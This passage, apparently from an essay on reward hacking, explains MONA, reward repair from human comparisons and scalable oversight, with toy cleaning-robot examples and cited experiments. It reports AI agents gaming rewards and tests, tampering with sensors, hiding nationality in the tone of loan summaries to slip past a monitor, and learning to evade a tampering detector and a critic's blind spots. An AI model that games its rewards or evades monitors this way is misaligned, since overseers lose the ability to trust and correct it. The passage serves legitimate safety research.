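The last agent gained nothing by tampering, so its 6 percent was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from replacing reward with approval. All the approval agents maximise only the approval of their next action, so they have no reason to look for the blocks. Without decoupling, however, they still threw the blocks when they came across them.

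The simulated supervisor was unusually good because its approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it took account of the long-term results of each action. It didn't need to recognise tampering, which is an advantage, but it had to know which actions would collect the most apples. Decoupling protects that judgement from the agent's interference but doesn't correct mistakes in it, so the agent still becomes more likely to take an action that people wrongly approve of in advance.

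### Approving a step before its results arrive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval against tricks that take several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent is trained to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help.

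Suppose the owner gives the robot 0.5 for fetching the vacuum cleaner and 0.45 for hanging a photograph near the camera, which she takes for a harmless decoration. In the next step, vacuuming earns 0.9 from the camera and doing nothing behind the photograph earns 1.0. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.4 and 1.45, so it favours the photograph. MONA compares 0.5 with 0.45, so it favours the vacuum cleaner, without the owner having to understand what the photograph is for. But if she had liked the decoration enough to give it 0.6, MONA would also have favoured the photograph.

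Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that its code could pass easily, but the code did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but prevented those for the code from influencing how the model wrote its tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

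In the second setting, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the penalty but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh applicant's income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary described her finances favourably, but it warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.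 The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

In the third setting, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so pushing in a second box raised the score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the most short-sighted agents did the task less reliably, but letting them look slightly further ahead could restore good performance without leading them to block the camera.

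Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on its later results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The trick returned, because the summary's tone influenced the copy too.

This restriction makes MONA discard strategies that people don't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it little approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

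MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. The agent could also game the overseer's approval, because it is rewarded for making its present step look useful. The method removes only the reward for preparing a trick in one step and benefiting from it in a later one. A model that already has a goal from another source might still carry out such a plan.

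### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

An owner who already has a roughly useful measurement may not want to start again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction $g$ from people's preferences:

$$\hat{r}_{\text{new}} = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

In each round, an agent trains on the current version of the reward. A person then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be an older system or a set of simple rules. The program adjusts $g$ to fit her comparisons.

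There are usually many ways to fit an answer. Suppose the reference policy always leaves the dirt and the trained robot covers the lens. The owner prefers the dirt, although the camera gives it 0.1 and the covered lens 1.0. The program could raise the score for leaving the dirt above 1.0, but the robot would then stop working. It could instead lower the score for covering the lens. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the second change by minimising

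$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^+ + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^-.$$

The first term measures how badly the corrected reward fits her preferences. $\mathcal{L}^+$ penalises corrections to behaviour in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. $\mathcal{L}^-$ penalises corrections to the preferred behaviour in pairs that it ranked wrongly. This suits a proxy whose errors are mostly overestimates, as the camera's are. The two penalties weaken over time in case that assumption is false.

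After the correction, the robot hides the dirt under the rug, because the camera still scores that at 0.95. The owner prefers this to leaving the dirt, since she values hiding it at 0.2 and leaving it at 0.1. The camera's scores rank the two in the same order, so the repair stops there and she never gets the 0.9 that cleaning would have given her. If the reference policy had sometimes cleaned, she would have preferred cleaning to hiding the dirt, and another correction would have led the robot to clean.

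The guarantee for the tested version of the method has the same limit. Once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every relevant pair of behaviours and make no random errors in their preferences. A different version, which also explores uncertain alternatives, has a stronger guarantee. Its total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so running four times as many rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. That result requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features, which it was not in most of the experiments.

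The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks where others had already found reward hacking. In one, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic and blocked a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. In another, a program choosing lockdown rules did not account for their political consequences and kept strict rules when infections were low. The third task involved insulin doses, and the fourth was set in a garden where standing at a sprinkler made dry tomatoes look watered.

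Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. The method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and usually needed fewer comparisons. After two rounds of repair it was clearly ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with one alternative. It also worked with a random reference policy, perhaps because such a policy occasionally does something worth copying.

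The comparisons came from the true reward function, with some random errors, rather than from people. In effect, the simulated evaluator could see everything relevant, including what might be hidden from a person. If the cleaning robot's owner had only photographs, she would prefer one taken with the lens covered to one showing a dirty floor, and the program would find nothing to repair. The corrected reward is still a proxy. In the insulin task, training on it for much longer than during the repairs eventually made the policy worse.

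### Help for evaluators

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge work they could not judge well alone. In critique, a second model looks for faults in the first model's work. For example, a critique of the cleaning robot's work could prompt its owner to look under the rug, which would take her a few seconds. In debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which is right.

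Both methods depend on a claimed fault being easier to check than to find. If the owner is away and has only photographs, she can't lift the rug to check, so she has to decide whether to believe the critic. Training on her decision then rewards the critic for being convincing.

A critic that finds most faults may also be less useful than it seems, because under optimisation the hardest fault to detect matters more than the average detection rate. Suppose a robot earns 0 for hiding dirt if the critic flags it, 0.95 if the critic misses it, and 0.9 for cleaning honestly. If the robot can't choose where it hides the dirt, a critic that catches only 6 percent of cases makes cleaning the better choice. But if there are ten hiding places and the critic knows nine of them, the robot can learn to use the tenth every time and earn 0.95.

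Uesato and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to detect tampering. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. They then used the detector as a penalty while training a new agent. That agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without the detector ending the episode. It had learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. More recently, the monitor in the loan experiment, also an evaluator's assistant, found almost nothing wrong while the model was still using nationality.

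That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitor's penalty may have contributed little to the concealment. When Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, the model earned reward for mentioning nationality but still hid the nationality in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

AI assistance works better when the work it checks isn't optimised to get past it. This was true when AI agents audited SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI, because the benchmark's tasks could not change in response to the audit. A developer could likewise use a critic to find problems for people to investigate, and keep its verdicts out of the reward. This loses some of the benefit, because the model doesn't learn directly from each criticism. Developers who keep retraining until the critic finds nothing are also still selecting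 for models that can get past it.

People could also judge an answer better if they saw its results. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to show evaluators simulated results of an AI system's advice. This could reduce flattery, because bad advice looks worse once its effects are visible. Farquhar and colleagues prefer judgements made in advance, because an agent can arrange results to look good, as the model did when its summaries influenced the fixed copy. However, an evaluator who sees no results may miss a bad answer.

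They advise making each step the largest piece of work that evaluators can judge accurately. For example, a cleaning robot's owner can judge a request to move the rug. A language model may write a thousand lines of code in one step, and a critic that helps reviewers understand the code would let the developer use larger steps with the same confidence.
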